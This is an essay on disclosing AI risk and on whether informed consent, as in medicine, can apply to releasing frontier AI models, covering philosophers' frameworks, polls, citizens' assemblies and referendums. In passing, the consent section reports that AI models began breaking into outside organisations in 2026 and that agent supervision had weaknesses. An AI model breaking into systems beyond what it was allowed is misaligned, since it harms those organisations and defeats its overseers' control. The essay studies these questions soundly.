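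The harms of alarm are easier for others to correct than the harms of silence. When Soares warns that everyone will die, Ng and LeCun can publicly explain why they disagree. When a developer keeps a danger secret, the people who would have objected don't know there is anything to discuss. This is a reason to prefer speaking, although public fear can outlast its refutation, as false fears about vaccines have. Speakers can also reduce many of the harms of alarm by stating the uncertainty, suggesting something useful to do and condemning violence, whereas people who are kept ignorant of a risk can't have a say in it.

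### Details that would help an attacker

In 2011 two research teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. An American advisory board asked the journals to leave out the methods, fearing that someone might use them to start a pandemic. The board reversed its position the following year, after the researchers had revised their papers, and the journals published them. Whether or not the reversal was right, keeping the methods private for a while had not required anyone to conceal the danger. The public still learned that such a virus was possible and could argue about whether anyone should do this kind of research.

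Anthropic did something similar in 2026 with Project Glasswing. According to 虎嗅网, it warned that frontier AI had crossed a dangerous threshold, and gave only twelve organisations, including Apple and Amazon's cloud business, access to the model that prompted the warning. It charged them $125 per million tokens (fragments of words) of output, and offered up to $100 million in credits. 虎嗅网 objects that a company that defines a risk can then set the price of access. That is a conflict of interest, and a good reason for outsiders to check who gets access and why. But Anthropic told the public about the danger while restricting the tool, which is far easier to defend than hiding the danger while releasing the tool widely.

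Withholding a detail is justified when the detail would help attackers more than it would help the people at risk. The speaker should say that she is leaving something out, let an independent body see it, and name a date or event after which she will reconsider. Without these conditions, speakers could cite "security" to hide anything embarrassing.

Revealing that a danger exists sometimes helps people exploit it. If security researchers announce that a particular program has a flaw, criminals learn where to look, so researchers often give the program's maker about 90 days to repair it before they publish. This delay is short, and the people who can fix the flaw hear about it immediately. The practice doesn't support keeping quiet about catastrophic AI risk in general, which researchers have discussed in public for years.

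The same distinction applies to reassurance. A developer that says its safeguards work must also disclose that someone got past them in a test, though it may withhold the exact wording that person used, because criminals could copy it.

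## Whether informed consent can be carried over from medicine to a technology

A patient has a right to refuse a treatment as well as to be told honestly about its risks. Philosophers have debated since the 1980s whether people exposed to a new technology should have a similar right to refuse, and whether it could work in practice.

### Why medicine requires consent

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses seven reasons for requiring consent in medicine. The simplest is protection. Patients usually know and care about their own interests more than their doctors do, and an ambitious researcher may be tempted to sacrifice a participant's health to a promising study. But protection doesn't explain why doctors must accept a Jehovah's Witness's refusal of a blood transfusion that would save her life. The usual explanation is autonomy, the idea that people should run their lives by their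 own values. Other reasons include trust in doctors, the prevention of fraud and coercion, people's special claim to their own bodies, and non-domination, the idea that nobody should live under another person's arbitrary control.

Some of these reasons apply to AI better than others. The reason based on control over one's body is weak here, because releasing a model touches nobody's body. Protection applies in part, because most citizens can't estimate the chance of a catastrophe better than researchers can, but they know better how much risk they would accept in return for a faster cure or cheaper software. Non-domination applies most directly, because a few companies are making decisions that could kill people who have no influence over them. But consent may not be the only remedy. The Encyclopedia points out that doctors under close enough supervision could not exercise arbitrary control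 even if the law did not require consent. By the same reasoning, a strict regulator could prevent much of the domination by AI companies without asking each citizen.

Governments don't seek everyone's consent to every policy that affects health. A change in traffic rules can affect thousands of accidents, and hardly anyone thinks each driver must agree to it first. A frontier model also affects many people at once, but as with a drug in a trial, nobody fully knows its effects. And while a public authority sets traffic rules, a private company decides when to release its model.

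### Technology as a social experiment

In their 1983 textbook *Ethics in Engineering*, Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger described engineering as a social experiment, because engineers learn some of a product's effects only after people start using it. If the public are the subjects of an experiment, it seems to follow that someone should ask for their consent. Engineers often can't identify everyone affected, so Martin and Schinzinger proposed two conditions for consent in such cases. Someone must publish the information a rational person would need, widely and in a form people can understand. A group that represents people with similar interests, concerns and exposure to the risk must then consent on their behalf.

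In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, Van de Poel (2015) finds both conditions inadequate. The information a rational person would need may not exist yet. It is also unclear whether the representatives must agree unanimously. If they must, any one of them can block a project, however useful. If a majority is enough, he doubts that the result still counts as informed consent.

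His own framework covers technologies that people have little practical experience with. That would clearly include a frontier model, but not a new bridge of a familiar design. Such technologies present a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. Early on, people can still change a technology but don't know what it will do to society. By the time they know, they may depend on it too much to change it easily.

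Van de Poel went through three codes for research on people, including the Nuremberg Code, and classified their rules under four principles: avoiding harm, doing good, respecting autonomy and being just. He then adapted the rules into sixteen conditions for introducing a technology. Four of them protect autonomy:

- "Experimental subjects are informed."
- "The experiment is approved by democratically legitimized bodies."
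- The subjects can influence how others set up, carry out, monitor, evaluate, adapt and stop the experiment.
- "Experimental subjects can withdraw from the experiment."

Van de Poel replaces each person's permission with approval by a democratic body. A majority could use that power to sacrifice a minority, so he relies on the subjects' influence, their right to withdraw and his conditions on justice to guard against this. The conditions on justice include extra protection for vulnerable people, a fair distribution of dangers and benefits, and compensation for irreversible harm. He treats all sixteen of his conditions as obligations that stronger moral reasons can override, not as a checklist.

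The framework works best for dangers that grow gradually. Van de Poel prefers small steps and close monitoring to prediction, which he thinks can draw attention to thrilling but improbable scenarios, such as tiny robots that copy themselves until they consume the planet. Small steps help with AI. The break-ins of 2026 revealed weaknesses in the supervision of AI agents before a catastrophe happened. But if the first clear sign of a danger is the catastrophe itself, nobody can learn from it in time.

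Jan Bergen proposes a stricter rule, under which an experiment with technology is responsible only if people can stop it and undo its consequences (Doorn, Spruit and Robaey, 2016, *Editors' Overview*). A developer that has published a model's weights can do neither. But taken literally, the rule would also exclude most inventions that have changed how people live.

Kroes (2015), in *Experiments on Socio-Technical Systems*, doubts that introducing a technology is an experiment in the scientific sense. A scientist normally stands outside the system she studies, sets the conditions and can end the experiment, but nobody stands outside a society whose laws, companies and workers are all part of how the technology operates. This matters for consent because a right to stop the experiment is of little use if nobody can stop it. If Anthropic ended its part of the AI experiment, for example, its rivals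 could continue theirs.

### The release of one model

Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 fell short of informed consent. The company disclosed a good deal in its public system card, but a reasonable reader would also want to know roughly what probability a rating such as "very low" stands for and how often earlier safeguards had failed. Some of that information can arrive after people have decided. Those who chose to use Claude in May did not know that Anthropic's models had begun breaking into outside organisations in April. If Anthropic didn't know either, it hid nothing, but its customers still lacked the information.

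Far fewer people understood the disclosure than could have read it. Most people in the survey by Battiston and colleagues did not know that language models work by prediction, which is easier to understand than a safety rating. If a fair opportunity to understand is enough for informed consent, Anthropic may have met its obligation to a software engineer who never opened the card. It is much harder to say this about a farmer in Bolivia who could also die in a catastrophe but doesn't read English and has never heard of the company.

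A patient who refuses an operation avoids its risks, but someone who refuses to use Claude remains exposed to any catastrophe it causes. Green (2023), in *Should AI Require Societal Informed Consent?*, makes the same point about self-driving cars, which can hit bystanders who never signed a consent form. People could protest against Opus 5, write to their representatives or buy a rival's product, but none of these would have given them a right to stop the release.

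An act of authorisation is the hardest element of informed consent to find. Subscribers authorised a monthly charge and agreed to terms of service. Anthropic decided to release Opus 5, but it could not give permission on behalf of the people it was putting at risk. California's SB 53 doesn't require developers to wait for anyone's approval before a release. The president, who was at least elected, signed the White House Accord in September, but the accord did not approve any particular model. The release therefore did not meet van de Poel's condition of democratic approval, though it partly met his condition that subjects are informed.

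### A veto for everyone

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson objects that informed consent doesn't work for groups, because it would let any affected person veto a project, however much it benefited everyone else. A patient's veto is tolerable because it normally stops only their own treatment, but one person's veto of a dam or an AI model would stop it for everyone.

Even a tiny rate of refusal makes unanimous consent almost impossible in a large group. Suppose an engineering project affects 10,000 people, each with an independent 0.1% chance of refusing. The chance that they all agree is 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about one in 22,000. For an even chance of unanimous consent, each person's probability of refusing would have to be below about one in 14,000. For a technology that affects eight billion people, it would have to be below about one in 11.5 billion.

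Real people don't decide independently. If the 10,000 lived in 2,500 households of four, and each household made a single decision with the same 0.1% chance of refusing, they would all agree about once in twelve cases. That is far more often than once in 22,000, but still much too rarely for a society to build much. Someone who didn't mind the project could also threaten to veto it unless the company paid him.

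A universal veto also favours whatever already exists. Suppose a new model would help find a drug that saves 50,000 lives a year, and one person blocks it. The 50,000 people who die each year did not consent to the delay. Their lack of consent may count for less, because the blocker failed to help them rather than attacking them, but it is odd for a system meant to respect everyone's choice to ignore it.

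Hansson's objection is convincing against requiring everyone's consent, but it doesn't follow that a company may decide alone, because there are many rules between the two. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) studies some of them mathematically. One rule accepts any option that a fixed share of people approve, such as 40% or 90%. Another gives minorities a veto in proportion to their size. If there were ten options, a group with 35% of the voters could block three under this rule, provided that its members agree on which three they like least and find all of them unacceptable.

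The proportional veto doesn't protect minorities in a yes-or-no decision. A group needs more than half the voters to veto one of two options, so if the only options are to release a model or not, the same 35% can't block either. Minorities therefore need more options, such as releasing the model only to hospitals or only after outside tests. This supports another of Hansson's complaints about informed consent, that people can only accept or reject a finished proposal when they should be helping to develop the alternatives. But whoever chooses the options could add three absurd ones so that the minority uses up its veto on those.

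### How technology differs from medicine

In *Informed consent in the fields of medical and technological practice*, Asveld (2006) compares the two fields in three ways, deliberately leaving aside the number of people affected.

Asveld thinks people mostly agree that medicine aims at health, but often disagree about what a technology is for. Opponents of third-generation mobile phone masts said that the existing network was good enough for messages and that the new masts were "nothing but games-antennas for addicted consumers". The aim also affects how people judge the means. Asveld notes that genetically modified microbes used for health largely escaped the fierce argument over genetic modification. AI developers may benefit from this difference when they talk about curing disease, even if their models are mostly used for tasks such as writing office emails.

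Asveld also thinks medical risks are easier to describe than those of a new technology. Doctors test a drug under controlled conditions and prescribe it for a particular purpose, so a patient can largely accept the experts' estimate and decide whether the risk is worth taking. Experts on a new technology make different assumptions about how people will use it and what could go wrong, so they disagree about the risk estimate itself. Experts disagree in this way about the risk of an AI catastrophe.

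A patient who visits a doctor has already accepted the basic ideas of medicine. Consent protects her from abuse, but it doesn't give her a chance to debate whether hospitals should exist. People exposed to AI have made no such choice, and many want to discuss whether anyone should build the most powerful systems.

Asveld concludes that decisions about technology need more debate than decisions in medicine, and that each individual should have less power to settle them. Her case for more debate is strong, but her case for less individual power is weaker, because even a patient who badly misjudges the odds of an operation may refuse it. Disagreement among experts could even be a reason to trust them less and give the public more power. The better argument against an individual veto is that it would bind everybody else, but that argument depends on the question of scale, which Asveld set aside.

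### Consenting to something nobody can foresee

Suppose a woman accepts the terms of an AI assistant in January, when it can only answer questions. By June the company has changed it so that it can manage her bank account and negotiate with other AI systems. In January neither she nor the company could have described what she was agreeing to. The philosopher Etye Steinberg calls this radical ignorance in *AI, Radical Ignorance, and the Institutional Approach to Consent* (2024). Such ignorance is worse than ordinary uncertainty, in which people know the possible outcomes but not how likely each one is.

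Steinberg argues that people also face radical ignorance in other situations where their consent seems valid. He attributes this to institutions, which can protect a person's autonomy well enough to make up for some of what she doesn't know. A patient who agrees to exploratory surgery can't know what the surgeon will find, but the surgeon needs a licence, other doctors can review his work, and the patient can sue if he is negligent. Users of an AI assistant might need similar protections, such as outside tests before any major change, clear notice of new abilities and an easy way to stop using it.

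Spruit, van de Poel and Doorn (2016), in *Informed Consent in Asymmetrical Relationships*, also think that uncertainty alone doesn't rule out consent. They were writing about nanomaterials, substances engineered at a tiny scale, whose health effects were poorly understood. They point out that volunteers in drug trials accept unknown side effects too, and that consent in such cases requires an open discussion of what nobody knows. Fyfe and Lanphier (2025), in *Autonomy Under Ignorance*, discuss a similar argument from bioethics, Daniel Villiger's view that patients can validly consent to treatments that may change their personality or values even though they can't fully anticipate the result.

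Taylor takes a different view in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance*. He thinks a person can decide autonomously while ignorant of the facts, but that her ignorance can still undermine her consent. If he is right, good institutions might protect the woman with the AI assistant and respect her autonomy, yet her agreement in January would still not be consent to what the assistant did in June. The disagreement matters most when something goes wrong, because if her consent were valid, the company could say that she had accepted the risk.

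The institutional reply is fairly convincing for customers who can leave when they learn something new. It is less convincing for a catastrophe such as extinction, because people cannot withdraw from it as a trial volunteer can after developing a rash. The reply also assumes that people gave imperfect consent, which institutions could then strengthen, but the farmer in Bolivia gave no consent at all.

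### Whether using AI counts as consent

A defender of the AI companies might say that the public has already agreed to AI development by using AI products. John Locke argued similarly in 1689 that anyone who so much as travels on a country's roads tacitly consents to obey its government. David Hume replied that we might as well say a man consents to a captain's authority by staying on a ship, even if he was carried aboard asleep and would have to jump into the sea to leave.

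The political philosopher A. John Simmons set out conditions under which silence or inaction can amount to consent. People must know that someone is asking for their consent, they must have a reasonable time and means to object, and objecting must not harm them too much. When a chairman asks whether anyone objects to moving a meeting to Tuesday, and nobody speaks, the members have consented. Asking a chatbot for a soup recipe does not meet the first condition, because no one has asked the user whether the company should build a superintelligence. Companies could put that question on the sign-up page, but users would probably click past it as they click past other terms.

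In *Disconsents*, Levinson and Pozen (2026) argue that American law has come to rely more on consent over the past fifty years, while unequal power, unequal information and common errors of judgement have made people trust it less. Digital contracts are one of their main examples. They also mention the much older principle that an agreement between two people doesn't justify the harm it does to a third. Even if every subscriber gave perfect consent to the risk of catastrophe, they could consent only for themselves.

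People can pay for a product without approving of everything its maker does. A pacifist who pays taxes helps to fund the army without consenting to a war. Each subscriber also contributes very little. Someone who paid Anthropic $20 a month in the first half of 2026 provided $120 of its $16.3 billion in revenue, or less than one part in 100 million. It would be more reasonable to argue that fairness requires people who benefit from AI to accept some of its burdens. That argument could at most justify burdens in proportion to the benefits, and it wouldn't show that people had agreed to them.

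Some people also can't easily refuse to use AI. Spruit and colleagues examine how a worker's dependence on her employer can make her exposure to a risk less voluntary. Similarly, an accountant whose firm requires her to use an AI model may lose her job if she refuses. Her use of it is very weak evidence that she accepts the risk to herself, let alone to her children.

The argument that people consent to AI's risks by using it fails completely for those who never use it, some of whom avoid it on principle. If use counts as consent, refusal should count as dissent, yet those who refuse are just as exposed to a catastrophe as users are.

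Future generations can't be told about the risk, refuse it or authorise anyone to accept it for them. Doctors treat an unconscious patient in an emergency because she would presumably agree if she could, and one could similarly ask whether people born in 2080 would accept the risk, but the answer depends on who is alive to give it. If AI cures most diseases and no catastrophe happens, the people of 2080 may be glad that we took the chance. That wouldn't show the chance was worth taking, since a man who wins a fortune at Russian roulette is also glad he played. If everyone dies in 2040, nobody will be born in 2080 to object. Future people can't consent to caution either, which might leave them without those cures. Their interests matter a great deal, but the present generation has to weigh them without their permission.

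### What better communication could repair

Suppose that every adult in the world received a perfect two-page summary of a new model's risks, in their own language, and understood it. This would solve most of the problems of disclosure and comprehension, except for risks that nobody knows about. Customers and investors could make much better decisions about their own money and data. Employees could decide whether to keep working for the developer, and voters could question their representatives more sharply.

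Suppose a third of those adults object. Their objection would give them no more power to stop the release and would not reduce their exposure to the model. Nobody would have authorised anything on their behalf. A better summary could not correct this, although it might make people angry enough to demand the power they lack.

*Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) describes a similar gap in North Carolina, where the state government has planned how to manage its own use of AI. A government can keep an inventory of its systems, publish a plan and even accept a duty to notify people without giving them a right they can invoke. The people affected may know that a system exists but have no way to contest its decisions or get them corrected.

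*Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (2025) lists some alternatives for researchers who can't get each person's consent: permission from a group or community, public notice, and a waiver from an independent ethics board. Public notice only informs people, while a community or a board can also refuse. The public has no such power when a company releases a frontier model. Even a waiver from an independent board would be a reason to go ahead without consent, not a form of consent, because the board is not the public. A developer that published an excellent system card could truthfully say that it had informed the public, but not that the public had agreed.

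## Collective decisions that could stand in for individual consent

Nobody can ask eight billion people for permission, and if Hansson is right, no single person should be able to block a technology for everyone else. A body acting for the public would therefore have to accept or refuse the risk. Van de Poel's condition of democratic approval does not specify which body. The table compares five candidates.

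| Procedure | Who decides | What they learn first | Can they refuse? | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elections and legislation | lawmakers whom voters choose | campaigns, hearings, expert advice | yes, by passing a law | everyone in the country or state |
| Referendum | all voters | campaign arguments | yes | everyone there, if the law makes it binding |
| Mini-public | citizens chosen by lot | a briefing and expert witnesses | they can recommend refusal | usually nobody |
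| Consent-based siting | people near a proposed facility | technical studies | yes, up to a fixed point | the developer, and later the community |
| Company consultation | people the company invites | what the company provides | no | nobody, unless the company agrees |

### Elections and legislation

Democracies already accept risks on everyone's behalf through ordinary representative government, as when legislatures allowed nuclear power. Lawmakers can question experts, weigh AI against other priorities such as hospitals and pensions, and repeal laws that work badly. Voters can also remove lawmakers, unlike members of a panel chosen by lot. On this argument, if the public wanted AI developers to stop, it would elect people who would stop them, and a special procedure would mostly help campaigners who had lost elections.

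This argument is strong once a legislature has made a decision, but Congress has never voted on whether companies may build superintelligence. They may do so because no law forbids it, and it is hard to treat the absence of a vote as a decision to accept a risk of extinction. The outcome of a vote also depends on what the law allows by default. A spokesman for Leading the Future, which opposes strict regulation, points out in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. So 41 of the 100 senators can keep frontier development legal, though they could block it if developers needed Congress's approval for each model.

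A voter also has only one vote per office to express views on AI, taxes and everything else. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* reports that in one October poll before the November 2026 midterms, fewer than 1% of voters named AI and data centres as the most important issue in their vote for Congress. Yet 55% of Ohio's voters called them a crucial or major factor. These results are compatible because an issue can matter to voters without being their top priority.

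Few candidates campaigned on catastrophic AI risk, though Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia mentioned the risk of extinction in his victory speech. Public First, the pro-regulation network, backed 17 candidates for Congress and ten won. Leading the Future backed 48 and 41 won, but it supported many candidates in safe seats, so its better record is weak evidence of what voters wanted. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning* that some Democrats are treating their victory as a mandate to act against technology companies, but someone who voted for Ossoff because of the cost of living was not voting on what to do about superintelligence.

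The closest thing to a public vote on AI was a set of local ballot measures on data centres. KJZZ's *Where voters stand on state ballot measures* (2026) counted at least 38 jurisdictions voting on them, and NDTV Profit later reported that 43 cities had chosen restrictions. Trenton, Ohio, banned data centres above 25 megawatts, and Hubbard, Ohio, banned new ones of any size. In Harwood, North Dakota, 75% voted against restrictions. These votes gave residents power over noise, land and perhaps electricity bills, but they barely changed anyone's exposure to a catastrophe, because a company that can't build in Hubbard can build somewhere else.

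### Referendums

A referendum lets people vote on one issue separately from others, and it can stop even a finished project. On 5 November 1978, Austrians voted on whether to open a completed nuclear power station at Zwentendorf. About 50.5% voted no, a margin of fewer than 30,000 votes, and the plant never operated. But Chancellor Bruno Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost, so some people probably voted against him rather than the reactor.

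Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* calls for a referendum on technologies that affect all of humanity. No country appears to have held one on advanced AI. The question would be difficult to write, because "Should AI development continue?" gives no suitable answer to voters who would allow it only after outside tests. Most voters would also learn about AI from the two campaigns, and the AI industry could easily outspend its opponents.

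### Mini-publics

A mini-public is a group of citizens chosen by lot who study a question and give a considered judgement. It usually has about 30 to 200 members, according to *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026). Organisers invite a random sample of the population, then hold a second lottery among those who accept, adjusted so that the group resembles the population in traits such as age, sex and education. The members read a briefing meant to be balanced, question experts, discuss the issue in small groups with a facilitator, and agree on a report.

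The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how this worked in Switzerland. The organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly selected people in the French-speaking part of the country. Of these, 734 completed a survey, 177 of those were willing and available for four days, and 40 took part in November 2025. The volunteers were more educated than the other respondents and less likely to be on the political right. The weighted lottery overcorrected the difference in education but only partly corrected the political one. It could not correct for unmeasured traits, such as an interest in AI.

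In the survey before the assembly, 63% of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable. The assembly's members spent the first day learning about AI, then chose priorities and wrote 20 proposals, including a federal AI office and support for people who change careers. The assembly's five themes were the role of the state, education, work, traceability and responsible practices. Its members also asked for limits on AI systems' power to make decisions on their own, but they were not deciding whether to accept a chance of catastrophe.

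In the earlier US Public Assembly on High Risk Artificial Intelligence, "high risk" meant uses such as health records and face recognition, not catastrophe. Forty randomly selected residents met online over eight days and heard eight experts. Zhang (2024), in *Public Participation is Essential to Decide the Future of AI*, reports that most wanted government agencies and courts, not developers, to decide who is accountable when AI causes harm. By the end, nearly all felt able to explain to someone else what AI is.

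Deliberation can make people more willing to accept a risk with conditions attached. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes a November 2025 forum in which 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents. Participants were cautious about medical and financial uses, but during the discussions they became open to them with safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before the agent completes an action. An ordinary poll with two answers would not have shown that their acceptance depended on safeguards.

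Researchers need a comparison group to find out whether deliberation caused such a change. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, from the same laboratory, compared 202 American participants with 273 who did not deliberate. That event dealt with algorithms that make decisions about jobs, healthcare and housing. No organiser appears to have asked a mini-public what chance of catastrophe it would accept in return for AI's benefits.

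A citizens' assembly's answer might not bind anyone. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) describes an imaginary British assembly of 100 people who deliberate for 60 hours, but the government promises only to respond publicly. In France, President Emmanuel Macron promised in 2019 to pass on the proposals of a citizens' climate convention "without filter", then rejected or weakened many of them. Ireland did better by following its assembly with a binding referendum. The assembly's 99 citizens studied abortion and recommended legalising it in 2017, and 66% of voters agreed the following year.

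### Consent to host nuclear waste

Some countries will not build a store for nuclear waste until the people near it agree. In 2010, Canada's Nuclear Waste Management Organization, which the nuclear industry funds, invited communities to volunteer to host a deep underground store. Twenty-two showed interest, and each could withdraw at any time until it signed a final agreement. The organisation paid for communities to hire their own advisers.

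By 2024 two areas in Ontario remained, South Bruce and Ignace. Votes showed that 51% of voters in South Bruce and 77% in Ignace were willing to host the store, and Ignace negotiated an agreement worth C$170 million over about 80 years. The organisation also needed the consent of the local Indigenous people. That November the Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation voted to let detailed study of the site near Ignace continue, but stressed that this was not approval of the project. The organisation chose that site ten days later. A neighbouring nation, Eagle Lake, went to court because it considered the site part of its territory too and nobody had asked for its consent.

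Offering payment can also reduce support. In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee surveyed residents of a Swiss area that was a likely site for a similar store. About 51% said they would accept it, but only 25% did when the researchers added an offer of money. Some people who would have accepted the store as a civic duty apparently refused to accept it for money.

A community's veto is tolerable in these cases because the waste can go somewhere else, and the community that refuses it avoids most of the risk. If Ontario refused an AI model, it would neither move the risk elsewhere nor avoid most of it. But governments could borrow consent in stages. A legislature could require separate approval to train a model, to use it inside the company and to release it, and could pay for independent advice before each decision. The right to withdraw consent would have to end before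 the developer published the model's weights, because nobody can recall them afterwards.

### Consultation run by AI companies

AI companies can reach more people than any government. In 2023, Anthropic and a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, collected principles for a model's behaviour from about 1,000 Americans. Landemore reports in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that the model refined on them was in some respects less biased than the standard one. In 2025 an AI interviewer questioned nearly 81,000 Claude users in a week. Yet a small internal team, advised by a few outside experts, wrote the new set of principles that Anthropic published in January 2026.

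OpenAI also agreed to be a "committed audience" for a public exercise on AI's risks, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *AI Risk Prioritization*. Meta and Microsoft were among the partners in Stanford's forum on agents. Participants can usefully influence how a product behaves, but they can't prevent its release. A survey of Claude users also leaves out everyone who refuses to use Claude.

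Landemore, a political theorist who has advised OpenAI, wants the companies to go much further. They would first use their models to survey people around the world about what AI should and should never do, and to produce a draft within months. People would then discuss the draft online with one another. Finally, national assemblies and referendums would feed into a global citizens' assembly, which could replace the draft.

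She acknowledges that AI models are not neutral summarisers. Some have values more extreme than those of the average person in any country surveyed, and the companies would control the tools that collected opinions about them. She expects the result to carry moral weight, like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, without being enforceable in court. That might be enough to influence what companies build, but it would not amount to asking permission, because companies could ignore the answer. To ask permission, a company would have to make a legally binding promise in advance to withhold a model if an independently run process rejected it.

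### "Strong public buy-in"

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute launched in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The public could therefore keep the ban in place even if scientists were satisfied. The statement doesn't specify which public must agree, how much support counts as strong, or who would measure it.

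More than 133,000 people have signed, about one in 60,000 of the world's population. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, reports that in an American poll the institute also commissioned, 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, while 5% supported the current unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". This doesn't follow, because the other 95% could include people who were undecided and people who want a race with rules.

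Different wording can produce apparent enthusiasm. In *Particip-AI*, Mun, Jiang and colleagues asked 295 Americans to imagine an AI, five to ten years away, with expert-level knowledge "or even better" that could solve problems creatively and connect to other devices. The description mentioned no dangers, and about 85% said the AI should exist. A person could give both this answer and the institute's majority answer without contradicting themselves, so neither poll settles whether the public has bought in.

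Companies could also manufacture approval. thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, who remembers hearing there that "we need to sell the public on AGI" (artificial general intelligence), or people would be angry and not let the company build it. Support won by advertising alone would look like buy-in in a poll, but it would not be informed consent.

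People can reverse a refusal but perhaps not an approval, so the number and timing of votes also matter. Suppose each vote on lifting the ban has a 40% chance of passing, independently of the others. A government that held up to five votes would have a 92% chance of winning at least one. If it had to win two in a row, any given pair of votes would have only a 16% chance of both passing. Nevada already requires voters to approve some constitutional amendments twice. A credible test of strong buy-in might have a mini-public study the issue and help write the referendum question, then require a two-thirds majority in each of two referendums a year apart.

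Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, objects that any practical version of the ban would be much less attractive than the statement. He thinks it would need a global authority with dangerous power, and he doesn't see how existing research could continue until someone had proved superintelligence safe. Scott Alexander replies that people can declare a shared aim first and design the policy later. Tegmark points out that campaigners rightly opposed child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". His comparison supports the ban better than it supports the conditions for lifting it, because opponents of child labour did not have to say what would make it acceptable again. The statement's supporters will eventually have to say who decides that the public has agreed.

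### Borders, briefings, speed and majorities

A national vote can't give consent for people in other countries who are exposed to the same risk. Austrians voted against nuclear power, and eight years later fallout from Chernobyl reached them. Even a unanimous American vote for superintelligence would give the consent of only about 4% of the people exposed to it. A global assembly like Landemore's could give the rest a say, but governments wouldn't have to follow its decisions. An international treaty could bind governments, and each could seek its own citizens' approval before signing. Both would take time, and a treaty would leave out people whose governments don't represent them. A national vote is still better than a company's decision, because it gives some of the people exposed the power to refuse.

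Whoever organises a mini-public chooses the briefing and the witnesses. Stanford had outside academics and non-profits check its forum's materials for balance. An organiser could also let developers and their critics each choose half of the witnesses, or two rival organisations could run separate assemblies on the same question. If both assemblies reached similar conclusions, the briefings probably didn't determine them. The choice of question is harder to correct, since an assembly asked how AI agents should behave may never discuss whether anyone should build more powerful ones.

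Developers also move faster than any of these procedures. The Swiss assembly's report appeared three months after its last session, and a verdict on a particular model could be out of date by then. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, answers that assemblies should leave emergencies to officials. Assemblies would decide in advance how much risk is acceptable and what officials may do in a crisis, then judge afterwards whether officials kept within those limits.

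A legislature can also make developers wait. In July 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some genetic engineering experiments at Harvard and MIT. A board of local residents without expertise in the subject studied the risks for several months and recommended allowing the research with extra safeguards, which the council made law in February 1977. The city manager appointed the board, so it was not a true mini-public, but the case shows that ordinary people can study a frightening technology and conclude that it should go ahead. The delay was bearable partly because companies worth more than a trillion dollars were not racing each other to do the research.

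Finally, a majority may impose a risk on a minority. Mini-publics don't reliably prevent this, because a simple random draw of 40 people has a 67% chance of including no one from a group that makes up 1% of the population. Organisers can reserve places for small groups, and a legislature can require compensation or a supermajority. But a supermajority rule has to favour one side. Requiring two-thirds to agree before development continues protects people who fear a catastrophe, while requiring two-thirds to agree before it stops protects people with fatal diseases who are hoping for a cure. Both groups have a serious claim, but only the first is trying to avoid a loss that would fall on everyone, including the patients.
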